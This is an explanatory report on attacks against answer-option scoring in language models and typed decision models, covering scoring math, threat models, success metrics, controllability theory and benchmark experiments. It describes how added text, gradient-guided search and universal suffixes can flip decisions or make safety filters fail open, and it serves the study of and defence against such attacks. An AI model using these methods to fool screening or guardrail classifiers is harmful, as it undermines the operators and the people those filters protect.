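# Attacks on answer-option scoring in language models

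## How a language model scores answer options and what an attacker can change

Option scoring gets a decision from a language model without having it write an answer. The caller supplies a question and a fixed set of answers, a program computes the probability the model assigns to each one, and the most probable answer becomes the decision. Researchers have graded language models on multiple-choice tests this way for years, and companies now use it to sort support tickets, rate the output of other AI systems and screen messages for abuse.

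The probabilities depend on everything the model reads, and in many of these uses, someone with a stake in the result writes part of that text. For example, a customer writes the complaint that the model routes, or a scammer writes the message that it screens. Adversarial text is wording that such a person chooses to push the probabilities toward a wrong answer. It often works, and researchers disagree about why. The fault may lie in the models, which react to words that should not matter, or in the practice of deciding by comparing scores. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing where the scores come from.

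### From tokens to scores

A language model reads text as tokens: common words, or pieces of rarer ones, from a fixed vocabulary that usually runs to tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes one number for every entry in that vocabulary. This number, the logit, is higher the better the entry fits as the next token. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides the result by the sum over the whole vocabulary:

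P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zᵥ))

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and v is the size of the vocabulary. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0 would give probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter. This helps an attacker, who only has to make the wrong answer more likely than the right one, even if its probability stays low.

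Many answers run to several tokens. The probability of the whole string is then the probability of its first token given the prompt, times the probability of the second token given the prompt and the first, and so on to the end. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so programs add logarithms instead. The sum is the log-likelihood of the option:

log-likelihood = log P(t₁ | prompt) + log P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | prompt, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

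The vertical bar means "given". Probabilities never exceed 1, so log-likelihoods are zero or negative, and values closer to zero mean more probable strings. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.7 in probability. The margin is the difference in score between the leading option and a rival, which an attack must overcome to make the rival win.

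A readout is the rule that turns a model's internal output into one score or probability per option. Ranking options by their raw log-likelihood is the plainest readout, and it has a known fault. Every additional token adds another negative number, so short options tend to beat long ones even when they are wrong, as Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, explain. The usual repair is to divide by the number of tokens:

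length-normalised score = log-likelihood / n

A cheaper readout looks at a single position. It takes the first token at which the options differ and ignores the rest:

first-token score = log P(first distinguishing token | prompt)

When the options go by the letters A, B, C and D, this is simply the log-probability of each letter.

Suppose option X has one token and a log-likelihood of −2.3, while option Y has four tokens and a log-likelihood of −6.0. X wins on the raw score by 3.7 nats, which makes it about 40 times as probable as Y. Y wins on the per-token average by 0.8 nats, with −1.5 against −2.3. The first-token result depends on how Y's log-likelihood is divided among its tokens. If they contribute −3.0, −1.5, −1.0 and −0.5, X wins, with −2.3 against −3.0. If they contribute −1.2, −2.3, −1.5 and −1.0, Y wins, with −1.2 against −2.3. An attacker who wants Y to win therefore has to make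 up a factor of about 40 under raw scoring but doesn't have to change anything under per-token scoring.

None of these rules is simply correct. The raw score gives the probability that the model would continue the prompt with exactly that string, but people who ask which department should handle a ticket rarely care about exact strings. The length-normalised score corresponds to a typical probability per token (a geometric mean, about 10 per cent for X and 22 per cent for Y), but stock phrases can inflate it. Once such a phrase has begun, its remaining words are close to certain, and a long run of near-certain tokens raises the average whether or not the phrase answers the question.

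Software that needs a percentage for each option usually applies softmax a second time, across the options alone. In the example, the raw scores become 98 per cent for X and 2 per cent for Y. Before that step, the model gave X only about 10 per cent and Y a quarter of one per cent. Nearly 90 per cent of the probability belonged to unlisted continuations, which the second softmax ignores. A reported 98 per cent may therefore mean that the model strongly favours an option, or only that it gave the other options even lower probability. Applying the same step to the length-normalised scores gives Y 69 per cent.

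The fourth readout needs a model trained for the purpose. A typed decision model returns a probability for each option its caller supplies and generates no text. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, describe how two open systems of this kind, LAYA and VON, arrive at their numbers. The program writes the question, the options and the text to be decided on into one input and places a marker token at each option. The network is an encoder, meaning that it processes the whole input at once instead of predicting the next token. At each marker the decision head, a small final layer, reads off one number zᵢ, and a softmax compares the k markers:

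P(option i) = exp(zᵢ/τ) / (exp(z₁/τ) + … + exp(zₖ/τ))

The constant τ is a calibration temperature. A larger τ makes the reported probabilities more even but never changes which option ranks first, so an attacker who wants a different answer needs to account for τ only if that answer must also clear a confidence threshold. The head doesn't sum over an option's tokens, which removes the obvious cause of the bias toward short options. As in the other three readouts, the last step is to choose the option with the highest score.

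Instead of using any of these four methods, a developer can let the model write a reply token by token and have a program search it for one of the allowed answers. This gives a decision but no probability. The reply may match no option or contain a refusal, and every token requires another pass through the network. However, the model can work through the problem before answering. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) cites earlier work on instruction-tuned models in which the first-token probabilities sometimes favoured one answer and the generated text another. It also cites evidence that forcing a bare answer hurts performance on tasks that benefit from intermediate steps. Scoring and writing can therefore differ in accuracy even without an attack, and any comparison of attacks on them has to account for that difference.

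### Three ways to write the prompt

The formulas don't specify what goes into the prompt. Cho and colleagues distinguish three formats, and a science question from their tests illustrates the difference. In the question, a planet spins faster after a meteorite hits it, and the test-taker must pick the most likely effect from four sentences. The correct answer is that the planet's days get shorter.

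In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question and a cue for the answer. The program scores each of the four answer sentences separately as a continuation, so the model never processes two of them together. In the symbols format, the prompt lists all four sentences with the letters A to D, and the program scores only the letter. Every scored string then has the same length, so the raw and length-normalised rules should give the same results, and their figures for this format are identical in Cho and colleagues' breakdown of one Llama model's answers. The hybrid format uses the same lettered list, but the program scores the letter together with the full sentence, so length affects the result again.

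Benchmarks are the oldest large-scale use of answer-option scoring. Cho and colleagues use three standard ones: HellaSwag, with 10,042 validation questions about how a described scene continues; the challenge portion of ARC, with 1,172 school science questions; and MMLU, with 14,042 questions from 57 subjects. An open-source program, the LM Evaluation Harness, runs the tests without anyone having to read the answers, and the researchers report accuracy for both the raw and the length-normalised scores. Scores of this kind also change with the wording of labels and the order of options, a weakness that researchers documented long before anyone built products on the method.

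### From label probabilities to typed decision models

A language model can grade a test or sort a mailbox with the same computation, using different answer options. Tang and Zheng trace this method back to pattern-exploiting training, which recast classification as filling a blank with one of a few chosen words. OpenAI's GPT-3 then popularised scoring by likelihood without task-specific training. That made it easy to do zero-shot classification, in which a developer names some categories and has a model sort text into them without supplying labelled examples. Search systems adopted a similar method, in which a reranker such as monoT5 compares the scores of "true" and "false" to decide whether a passage answers a query. Other researchers built judges, which are models that score another model's output against written criteria. Researchers had earlier built classifiers that pass a case to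 somebody else when their confidence is low.

The startup TypeSafe AI built a product on these ideas. Jev, released on 15 September 2026, was the first commercial typed decision model. *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the announcement by the company's founder (Almeida, 2026), describes Jev as a function call that takes unstructured data and returns typed, probabilistic decisions. ("System One" is the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking.) The announcement lists response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds and a price of 4.2 US cents per million input tokens, with no charge for output. TypeSafe trained Jev with a method it calls Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, which aims for probabilities that match how often the answers turn out right. The company has not published the architecture or the training data, so it is unknown whether Jev uses anything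 similar to the decision-head formula above, which describes LAYA and VON.

Tang and Zheng define the class by three properties of its interface. First, the caller specifies the options when making the request, and the answer must be one of them. Second, one request can contain several questions about the same material, and the model answers each without access to its other answers. Third, the interface returns the probabilities, which other software is meant to act on.

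A request contains the judged text (the document, message or record the model must decide about) and at least one question. A multiple-choice question has an instruction and a set of options. Each option has an option label, which is a short name such as "billing", and an option definition, which describes what the label means, such as "invoices, payments and refunds". In an example from Journal du Net's *Jev*, the judged text is an email from an employee whose password has stopped working 20 minutes before a presentation, and the question is which department should handle it. Jev also takes yes-or-no questions, which return a single probability, and questions about a position on a scale. OpenAI's version of the scale question returns the probability-weighted average of the levels, so added text can change the score without changing the most probable level.

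Copies appeared within days. By 25 September, Tang and Zheng had found at least fifteen open systems with a similar interface and descriptions of the readout for eight of them. Six of the eight use the first-token readout under a new name. They take an ordinary generative model and compare the scores of the permitted answer tokens, usually the option letters, at one position. LAYA scores a marker for each option, as described above, and Open-Jev averages the model's internal representation over each option's name and definition.

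Larger vendors soon followed. Cloudflare's *Introducing Clef* (2026) announced two open models on 1 October. According to IT之家's *Cloudflare 推出基于 Qwen 的开源多模态决策模型 Clef*, both build on existing Qwen language models and accept requests in Jev's format. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026) reported that OpenAI previewed its Decisions API on 29 September and made it generally available on 22 October, and that it runs on the general-purpose model GPT-6 Luna. The main attraction is speed. UA.News' *OpenAI opens Decisions API to all customers* cites the head of OpenAI's API business as saying that some tasks that took one to three seconds now take 100 to 180 milliseconds.

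In the 28 early papers that Tang and Zheng reviewed, the typed readout was no more accurate in itself than comparable label-probability readouts. One of those papers matched the underlying model, the data and the training budget, and found that a dedicated decision head did no better than the model's ordinary token scores. The 28 papers are limited evidence for lasting conclusions, since they come from a six-day period and nearly all of the hosted ones are about the same version of Jev. But so far the new models look like a faster and tidier form of an old method, and there is good reason to expect findings about attacks on the old method to carry over.

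Other people's software now uses these models in different ways. Some replace one step in a fixed process, such as filling in a form field. Some steer an agent by choosing which tool it calls next, or decide which model should handle a programming task. Others produce data, for instance by assigning codes to the narratives in crash reports. Many are used as judges or screeners. Systems in the early papers look for scam calls, check radiology reports and sift security findings, and Almeida lists guardrails and the detection of jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its rules) among Jev's intended uses.

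Wrong decisions do the most direct damage in screening. A safety filter can fail open, allowing what it should block, or fail closed, blocking what it should allow. Most attackers want the filter to fail open, but failing closed is useful to anyone who wants to suppress a competitor's or critic's messages.

In nearly all of these roles, a program acts on the probability as well as the answer. *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026) gives the example of a customer who complains of being charged twice. The model assigns the message to billing with a probability of 0.95. The software forwards the message automatically unless the probability is below a threshold the developer has set, in which case it passes the message to a person. OpenAI advises developers to include a fallback option such as "other". This is sensible because softmax makes the options' probabilities add up to 1, even when none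 of the other options fits.

Jev cannot return a department that does not exist, because it must choose from a closed list of answers. Vendors present this list as a safety property, and Almeida says that Jev "can't" hallucinate, which is right in this narrow sense. But Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* noted in Jev's first weeks that it can still misclassify its input or fall victim to adversarial attacks. The software accepts any department on the approved list as valid, even if it is the wrong one.

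### What an attacker can change and see

Different people write the different parts of a request, and how alarming an attack is depends a good deal on which part it needs.

The judged text is the most exposed part of the input, because outsiders routinely write it. *JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) bases its threat model on this exposure. The attacker is the subject of the decision or anyone else who can write into the record, for example through a contact form. They may append text to one field, such as the complaint, the contract clause or the code change, but cannot change anything else, including the question and the options. A person who read the altered record would still give the original answer.

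An option's text is harder for an attacker to change. In a benchmark, whoever writes the wrong answers controls it, so edits to it mainly test how trustworthy the benchmark is. In deployed software, the options can come from outsiders when the model picks among candidates such as competing search results or product offers. The prompt format then determines which scores an edit can affect. In the cloze format, rewriting an option changes only its own score, though the second softmax still shifts every option's percentage. In the symbols and hybrid formats, all the options are in the prompt, so the new wording can change each option's score directly.

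The developer normally sets the question and the option labels. Birur and colleagues point out that attacking option names requires access to the operator's list of answers, which an ordinary complainant does not have. Experiments that rename labels are still worth running, though more to find out what a decision depends on than to model real attacks. Through such experiments, Azizi and colleagues found that labels often influence the decision more than definitions do. Whether a label can affect the decision also depends on the software. LAYA puts both the label and the definition into the model's input, whereas VON puts in only the definition and uses the label just to name the result, so an attacker cannot influence VON's decision through the label.

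Developers often put a few worked examples in the prompt before the real case. Cho and colleagues use up to ten, which they draw at random from each benchmark's training questions. If a company instead drew its examples from past customer records, a customer could plant one. That record could influence decisions about many other people's text, while a sentence appended to a complaint could affect only the decision about that complaint.

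None of the four formulas has a term for who wrote each part of the input. The model receives the developer's rule and a stranger's request as one sequence of tokens, and the scores depend on the whole sequence. Developers can mark where each source's text begins and ends and train the model to treat the sources differently, but the scoring step does not enforce that separation.

An attacker's knowledge of the model matters as much as their access to the text. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change at each position of the input would raise or lower the margin. The attacker can then use the gradients to guide the search for changes instead of guessing blindly. Anyone who downloads an open model such as LAYA can do this.

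A black-box attacker sees only the answers that the system returns, and these vary widely in how much they reveal. If the system returns probabilities, the attacker can learn even from a failed attempt. For example, an edit that lowers the right answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.88 has helped, even though the decision did not change. Attacks that use the system's responses in this way, or that exploit knowledge of its defences, are called adaptive. How much the attacker learns per query depends on rounding. In the comparison by Birur and colleagues, Jev and OpenAI's service report two decimal places, while Clef and three smaller open models report four. Jev's lowest reported value is 0.01, and Tang and Zheng cite a study in which no zero appeared in 2.4 million answers. If Jev rounds in the ordinary way, a wrong option can climb from 0.5 per cent to just under 1.5 per cent, a gain of about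 1.1 nats, while the attacker sees no change. Rounding therefore slows an attacker at the start of a search, when the target option is still far behind, but does so much less once the two options are close.

An attacker who sees only the chosen option has a harder task still, because nearly every attempt looks the same until one succeeds. Many real attackers would see even less. Someone who files a complaint learns only which department replies, perhaps three days later. The threat model in *JevBreak* gives the attacker more information than that, providing the full set of probabilities on every query. This is still plausible, because anyone can buy access to a hosted model, guess the operator's question and options, and rehearse there before sending the real message. Attackers who cannot rehearse against the actual target have good reason to want a universal suffix, a short added text that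 flips decisions on many inputs, including inputs not used to find it.

### Counting successful attacks

A flip is a change from a correct decision to a wrong one after an attack. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that reach their goal, counted only on decisions that were correct beforehand:

attack success rate = successful attacks on initially correct decisions / all attacks on initially correct decisions

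The restriction matters because without it, the model's existing errors would count towards the attack's success. If a filter judges 80 of 100 messages correctly and an attack flips 40 of those 80, the success rate is 50 per cent. Counting every wrong decision after the attack would give 60 per cent, because it would include the 20 messages the filter had already misjudged. With that method, even a weak attack would appear highly successful against a very inaccurate model.

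The drawback is that each model has its own denominator. A weak model may get only the easy cases right, and if those also have the widest margins, the attack success rate will make the model look more robust than it is. Birur and colleagues therefore report the denominators and add a second measure, accuracy under attack, which is the share of all records that the model judges correctly and that no attack can change. For the filter in the example, it is 40 per cent.

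The attacker's goal also has to be explicit. Some experiments count any wrong answer as a success, but *JevBreak* counts only the one the attacker picked in advance, which is closer to what a person with an interest in the outcome would want. A task with six options then yields five separate attacks on each record, and the study's 240 records yield 990. For a filter with two options, allow and block, the two ways of counting give the same result. With nine options the results can differ widely, and a targeted success rate of 30 per cent may indicate a worse weakness than an untargeted rate of 50 per cent.

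A success rate should be reported with the number of queries allowed and how often the model's answers change without an attack. *JevBreak* allows up to 256 queries for each record and target, and an attack that fails after ten might succeed after two hundred. Jev is also not fully deterministic. In the studies that Tang and Zheng review, 4 of 510 labels differed when researchers sent the same requests again, and in a separate test on 300 questions, at most 1.33 per cent of decisions changed. A flip rate of 1 or 2 per cent could therefore be noise. To guard against this, Birur and colleagues send each successful attack a second time and count it only if it produces the wrong answer again.

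## What theory says about moving option scores

To change a decision between two options, added text only has to move their scores relative to each other. Call the leader's log-score s₁, the rival's s₂ and the margin m = s₁ − s₂. Softmax across the two options turns the margin into the leader's reported probability p, and the same formula run backwards recovers the margin:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)), so m = log(p / (1 − p))

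A reported probability of 0.60 is a margin of 0.41 nats, 0.95 is 2.94 and 0.99 is 4.60. If the added text changes the leader's score by Δ₁ and the rival's by Δ₂, the decision flips when

Δ₂ − Δ₁ > m

An attack can flip the decision without making either option likely. Suppose a model gives the leader 6 per cent of its probability and the rival 4 per cent, with the rest spread over unlisted continuations. The software normalises over the two options and reports 0.60 for the leader. An attacker then adds text that cuts the leader to 1 per cent and the rival to 2 per cent. This moves the log-probability margin by 1.10 nats and flips the decision. The software now reports 0.67 for the rival, although the model gives it a probability of only 2 per cent.

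If the software acts only on answers above a probability threshold, the margin an attacker must move depends on the goal. Suppose there are two options, the threshold is 0.95, and the right answer starts at 0.99. Getting the wrong answer accepted requires moving the margin by 4.60 + 2.94 = 7.54 nats. An attacker who only wants to overload the queue for human review needs 1.65 nats, enough to bring the right answer down to 0.95. With more than two options, the leader's probability does not determine the margin. A leader at 0.60 is 0.41 nats ahead of a single rival at 0.40, but 1.79 nats ahead if the nearest of several rivals has 0.10.

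Nats measure how large a change an attack needs, but not how hard that change is to produce. A decision head with a calibration temperature of 2 reports 0.60 when its raw scores differ by 0.81, so two models that report the same probability may differ considerably in how hard they are to attack. Experiments are needed to determine how many nats a sentence can shift the scores.

### What the options contribute on their own

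Some of the margin exists before the model has read the question. To isolate it, Cho and colleagues score each option twice, once normally and once with an empty string in place of the question. The score without the question is the choice-driven part, and whatever the question adds or takes away is the question-driven part. With Q for the question, C for any list of options in the prompt and x for the option being scored:

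log P(x | Q, C) = log P(x | C) + [log P(x | Q, C) − log P(x | C)]

The margin between two options splits in the same way. Suppose the leader scores −3.0 without the question and −2.5 with it, while the rival scores −5.0 without it and −3.5 with it. The options alone contribute 2.0 nats to the leader's margin, and the question contributes −1.0 because it raises the rival's score more, so the leader wins by 1.0. Cho and colleagues call a decision choice-sensitive when the options contribute more to the margin than the question does, which held for roughly 20 to 60 per cent of decisions in their tests.

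Splitting a score into choice-driven and question-driven parts is only a way of dividing it up, and the result depends on the baseline. A prompt with a placeholder instead of a question is an odd input, and a different placeholder would give a different split. The choice-driven part isn't always a fault, since an option that makes little sense after any question should score low. Still, the split shows how an attack depends on what the attacker can write. An attacker who writes an option can raise its choice-driven part directly, while one who writes only the judged text has to work through the question-driven part.

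In the cloze format, where the prompt doesn't list the options, the choice-driven part is roughly log P(x), the log-probability of the string with nothing to answer. Bayes' rule then shows what a raw score measures:

log P(x | Q) = log P(x) + log [P(Q | x) / P(Q)]

P(Q) is the same for every option, so ranking by raw score adds how well an option accounts for the question to how common its string is anyway. Length affects the second term. If each token lowers a string's log-probability by 2 nats on average, a six-token answer starts 8 nats below a two-token one, and the probability of the question given the longer answer must be about 3,000 times higher for the two scores to be equal.

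Dividing by length replaces that bias with the one towards stock phrases. If such a phrase's first token costs c nats and its other n − 1 tokens cost r each, then

average = −(c + (n − 1)r) / n

As n grows, c contributes less to the average, which approaches −r. With c = 6, r = 0.1 and n = 20, the phrase averages −0.395 per token. A correct three-token answer at −1.5 per token has a raw score 3.4 nats higher than the phrase, but its average is 1.1 nats per token lower. So anyone who can write an option and knows how it will be scored knows to try short, common wording for raw scores and long, predictable wording for normalised ones.

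### Rare wordings and favoured labels

The case against reading raw scores as judgements goes back to *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021). In its lead example, the question is what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A person would pick the whirlpool bath. But a language model spreads its probability over every string it could write, so "bathtub", which isn't an option, takes much of the probability that "whirlpool bath" should have had. Because strings with the same meaning compete for a fixed total, a correct option in a rare wording can score lower than a wrong one in a common wording.

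Two other examples in the paper look much like attacks. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 scores "USA" higher than "Canada", but it scores "Canada" higher when the other option is written "U.S. of A." When asked why a bar closed, it gives "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and a version that says 3:30 about −20. Changing the time by half an hour therefore shifts the score by about four nats, which is more than the margin behind a reported probability of 0.98.

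Their correction divides an option's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral cue, such as the word "because". In logarithms this is the question-driven part with a different baseline. It often helps, but no rule wins everywhere, as the accuracies of the largest GPT-3 model show:

| Test | Raw | Length-normalised | Divided by prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
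| HellaSwag | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC Easy | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

Holtzman and colleagues suspect that when length normalisation works, it does so by roughly approximating the same correction. Tokenisers tend to produce tokens of similar frequency, so a string with more tokens is usually rarer.

They also tried to remove the competition altogether by turning cause-and-effect questions around, so that the model scores one fixed sentence after each option. They conclude that competition is the main reason raw scoring does badly. The evidence for this is weaker than they suggest, because raw accuracy rose for four of eight model sizes, stayed level for one and fell for three, including the largest.

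Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when the effect can matter at all. Even if every bit of unlisted probability belonged to synonyms of the runner-up, it could change the decision only if it exceeded the gap between the top two. With 0.55 on the whirlpool bath and 0.35 on the puddle, 0.10 is left over, and 0.45 still loses to 0.55. The condition for safety is

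1 − (total probability on the options) < P(first) − P(second)

Listing the options in the prompt usually satisfies this condition. With instruction-tuned models and two worked examples, surface form competition could have affected at most 5 per cent of decisions on each of three datasets. The newer products show the model its options, so surface form competition, though a real weakness of cloze scoring, can't explain much of what goes wrong in a typed decision model.

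Labels introduce their own bias, and listing them in the prompt doesn't remove it. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 one negative and one positive film review as examples, then "N/A" in place of a third review. The model put 61.8 per cent on "Positive", which in this report's terms is a head start of 0.48 nats. The paper attributes such head starts to models favouring labels that are frequent among the examples, appear near the end of the prompt, or are common words in the training data. Three positive examples followed by one negative led a small GPT-3 model to answer "Negative" nearly 90 per cent of the time. In a sorting task with 14 equally frequent topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

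The combined result is typically a shift in the output distribution. For one sentiment prompt, moving the cut-off for "Positive" from 0.50 to 0.68 gave 94 per cent accuracy, so the model was separating the reviews well and only its zero point was off, by 0.75 nats. Zhao and colleagues correct this shift with contextual calibration. In a filter, a shift towards "allow" moves every correctly blocked message closer to the boundary by the same amount.

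If added text also acted as a plain shift of, say, 2 nats, it would flip every decision with a margin below 2 nats, whatever the input was about, which would make it a universal suffix. Zhao and colleagues don't draw this inference. The theory doesn't guarantee that such a text exists, but it would explain why one might.

### Whether returned probabilities fit together

A model doesn't quite have one probability for each answer, although we have assumed this so far when reading margins off the probabilities. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested whether the numbers from Jev satisfy the axioms of probability. They used 160 items, each with three labels of which exactly one applies. For each label X, they asked yes-no questions about "X", "not X" and the other two labels taken together. They also asked a multiple-choice question covering all three labels.

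The probabilities of "X" and "not X" should add up to 1. Jev's sums are off by 0.064 on average, about five times the error that random variation between identical requests would produce. Qwen3.8-27B, an open general-purpose model, is off by 0.293 when Li and colleagues read the probability off the first token, and by 0.122 when the model writes the probability out. Jev's sums are further off when it is unsure, with an average error of 0.142 for answers near the middle of the scale and 0.018 for the most confident ones. When asked about the three labels separately, Jev gives probabilities that sum to 1.14 on average. Its multiple-choice probabilities sum to 1 only because the readout forces them to.

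Qwen rejects both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs when judged by its first-token scores, but leans towards accepting both when judged by the probabilities it writes out. The same weights produced both sets of numbers, so a good part of this incoherence comes from how the question is asked and how the answer is read.

These tests show that a margin depends on the form of the question, though none involved an attacker and an incoherent model isn't necessarily easy to fool. Jev's yes-no and multiple-choice probabilities for the same label differ by 0.09 on average. Near an even split, that difference is 0.36 nats, almost the whole margin behind a reported 0.60. A developer who tunes a threshold on one form and deploys the other may lose that much margin before anyone attacks. Jev's yes-no answers in the study stopped at 0.99, so a reported 0.99 may correspond to a margin well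 above 4.60 nats.

### How far a prompt can steer the next token

Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how inputs steer a system, offers a more general approach. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) treat the prompt as the control input and ask which outputs it can produce from a given starting text. They call a model k-ε controllable on a set of pairs of starting texts and target outputs if, for all but at most a share ε of the pairs, some prompt of at most k tokens produces the target.

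Their theorem concerns a single self-attention layer, the part of a transformer in which tokens exchange information. The layer receives some fixed tokens and k tokens that the controller chooses, all represented as vectors of limited length. Its output at each fixed position is the sum of a contribution from the fixed tokens and one from the chosen tokens. To hit a target exactly, the chosen tokens have to cancel whatever part of the fixed contribution points away from it. Since each chosen token can contribute only so much, the target is out of reach if at any position i

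‖Y⊥ᵢ‖ > k γᵢ

Y⊥ᵢ is the part of the layer's output that is perpendicular to the target when the output is computed from the fixed tokens alone. The constant γᵢ depends on the fixed tokens, the layer's weights and the permitted vector lengths. The limit grows in proportion to k, so it rules out fewer targets when the prompt is longer, as the survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) also stresses.

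A bound of this kind can prove that a target is unreachable, but not that one is reachable. It also covers only one layer, whereas a language model has many, with other components in between. The bound can't be used to calculate how safe a filter is.

Bhargava and colleagues took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and searched for prompts of up to ten tokens that, when placed before a passage, would make a chosen token the model's most probable continuation. They built the shortest prompts backwards from the target token, and for longer ones they used greedy coordinate gradient, a search that uses the model's gradients to pick promising token swaps. On Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, they could make the model predict the token that came next in the original text at least 97 per cent of the time, and any of the 75 tokens the model ranked highest at least 85 per cent of the time.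 When they drew targets evenly from the whole ranking, success on Falcon-7b fell to 46 per cent.

"A prompt can produce any token" overstates the finding, though the failures are weak evidence that some tokens are unreachable, because a better search might have succeeded. More surprisingly, among the tokens the search did reach, those with a low initial rank did not necessarily need longer prompts. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after four or fewer tokens were added to the prompt. The margin may therefore be a poor measure of difficulty, since even the big change needed to overcome a wide margin may not take much text.

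Later theorems are more general but further from practice. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that transformers of the common GPT type are almost always surjective, meaning that for every possible output, some input produces it. The proof uses the fact that each block computes f(LN(x)) + x, where LN rescales its input to a bounded size, so the size of f(LN(x)) can't exceed some bound M. An input x produces the output y when x = y − f(LN(x)). The right-hand side always lies within a ball of radius M + ‖y‖ + 1, so it defines a continuous map from that ball into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, such a map leaves some point unmoved, and that point is an input that produces y.

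But the theorem's input is a set of vectors that the attacker controls completely, while real attackers choose tokens from a fixed list. Jiang and Haghtalab say that the theorem doesn't directly cover prompts. It also doesn't provide an efficient way to find the input.

Some next-token distributions are harder to produce with real prompts than others. In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) searched for prompts that make a model reproduce a target distribution. They came closest when the target was either concentrated on a few tokens or spread very widely, and did worse in between. This hints that pushing a model to a confident wrong answer may be easier than steering it to a specific intermediate probability, though their targets covered the entire vocabulary, not a short list of options.

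Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, seem at first to contradict all this, since they find control fragile. They asked three small models for text of a given formality and corrected them over five turns. Without examples, none could be brought to every level. The difference lies in the inputs, which were ordinary requests and not strings from an optimiser. Their main contribution is a guarantee for testing models from outside. If N outcomes are possible, then

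n ≥ max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

random inputs will, with confidence 1 − δ, reveal every outcome that has a probability of at least p. For a filter with two answers, 368 inputs are enough to expose, with 95 per cent confidence, any answer that comes up at least 1 per cent of the time. The guarantee holds only for the distribution that supplied the inputs. An attacker's suffix may be a string that random sampling would never produce, so a clean result from such a test is no evidence against a deliberate search.

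### From reachable tokens to insecure decisions

It is tempting to go straight from these results to the conclusion that option scoring is insecure. The step needs an extra premise about what the attacker may do. Let A be the set of additions open to a particular attacker. A decision with margin m is safe from that attacker if

the largest value of Δ₂ − Δ₁ over all additions in A < m

The control results assume a more capable attacker than a typical outsider. Bhargava and colleagues had the model's gradients, and ten tokens from Falcon's vocabulary of 65,536 allow 2¹⁶⁰ different strings. An outsider with a few hundred queries can try almost none of these, and the existence of a winning string is little use to an attacker who can't find it. The experiments also put the added text before a short passage, whereas a customer's text usually sits inside a longer request that also contains the developer's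 question and the options.

The more basic problem is that the theorems don't distinguish manipulating a model from the model responding to relevant information. The experiments count a prompt as a success even if it produces the target token by changing the subject, which may not be an attack in a decision system. If a customer adds "I was also charged twice", the probability of "billing" should rise, and a classifier whose scores no added text could change would be useless. An attack has to leave the right answer unchanged. Random-looking strings can meet this condition, though a human reader or a simple check may notice them.

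In other respects, attacking an option scorer is easier than what Bhargava and colleagues did. They had to make a token score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, while an attacker has to beat only the other listed options, and there may be just one. A complaint can also be much longer than ten tokens, and its author can concentrate on cases where the margin is small. Theory alone can't determine which of these differences matters most.

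The same experiments are also weak evidence against scoring in particular. They measured which token the model would write next, so they apply equally to systems that let the model write its answer. If writing is safer, the advantage must come from intermediate reasoning before the answer, and Bhargava and colleagues list the effect of such reasoning among their open problems.

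## Experiments that edit benchmark questions and answer options

Benchmarks make it easier to find out how far a given sentence moves option scores and whether the movement is a mistake, which theory alone doesn't show. Every question has a known right answer, so researchers can change one option, leave the rest of the prompt alone and count the decisions that go wrong.

Cho and colleagues presented the most direct experiments of this kind at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They tested Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, using the cloze, symbols and hybrid formats. Before editing anything, they measured how often the options already influenced a model's choice more than the question did.

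### How much the options decide

Choice sensitivity, the share of decisions that depend more on the options than on the question, was about 0.5 to 0.6 in the cloze format and 0.2 to 0.4 in the symbols and hybrid formats. Showing the model all the options therefore reduces this dependence, but it remains common.

A model can use the question and still make a choice-sensitive decision. If the options contribute 1.1 nats to the margin and the question contributes 1.0, the decision counts as choice-sensitive even though both favour the same answer. Choice-sensitive decisions can also be right, and how often they are depends on the format. Cho and colleagues break down the MMLU answers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. With raw scores in the cloze format, the options dominated 52 per cent of decisions, and only 32 per cent of those were right, against 59 per cent of the decisions that the question dominated.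 In the symbols format, the options dominated 24 per cent of decisions, and 60 per cent of those were right, against 70 per cent for the rest. A model that sees four options together can sometimes rule out the implausible ones, whereas if it scores each string separately, the options' contribution mostly reflects how common each string is.

Dividing scores by length didn't lower choice sensitivity, and on ARC in the cloze format it sometimes raised it. Adding worked examples made hardly any difference in the cloze format and tended to increase choice sensitivity in the other two formats. Instruction tuning lowered choice sensitivity in all but one comparison, and larger models were generally less sensitive, most clearly in the cloze format. Accuracy is a poor guide to choice sensitivity, since the correlation between them on HellaSwag was only −0.36.

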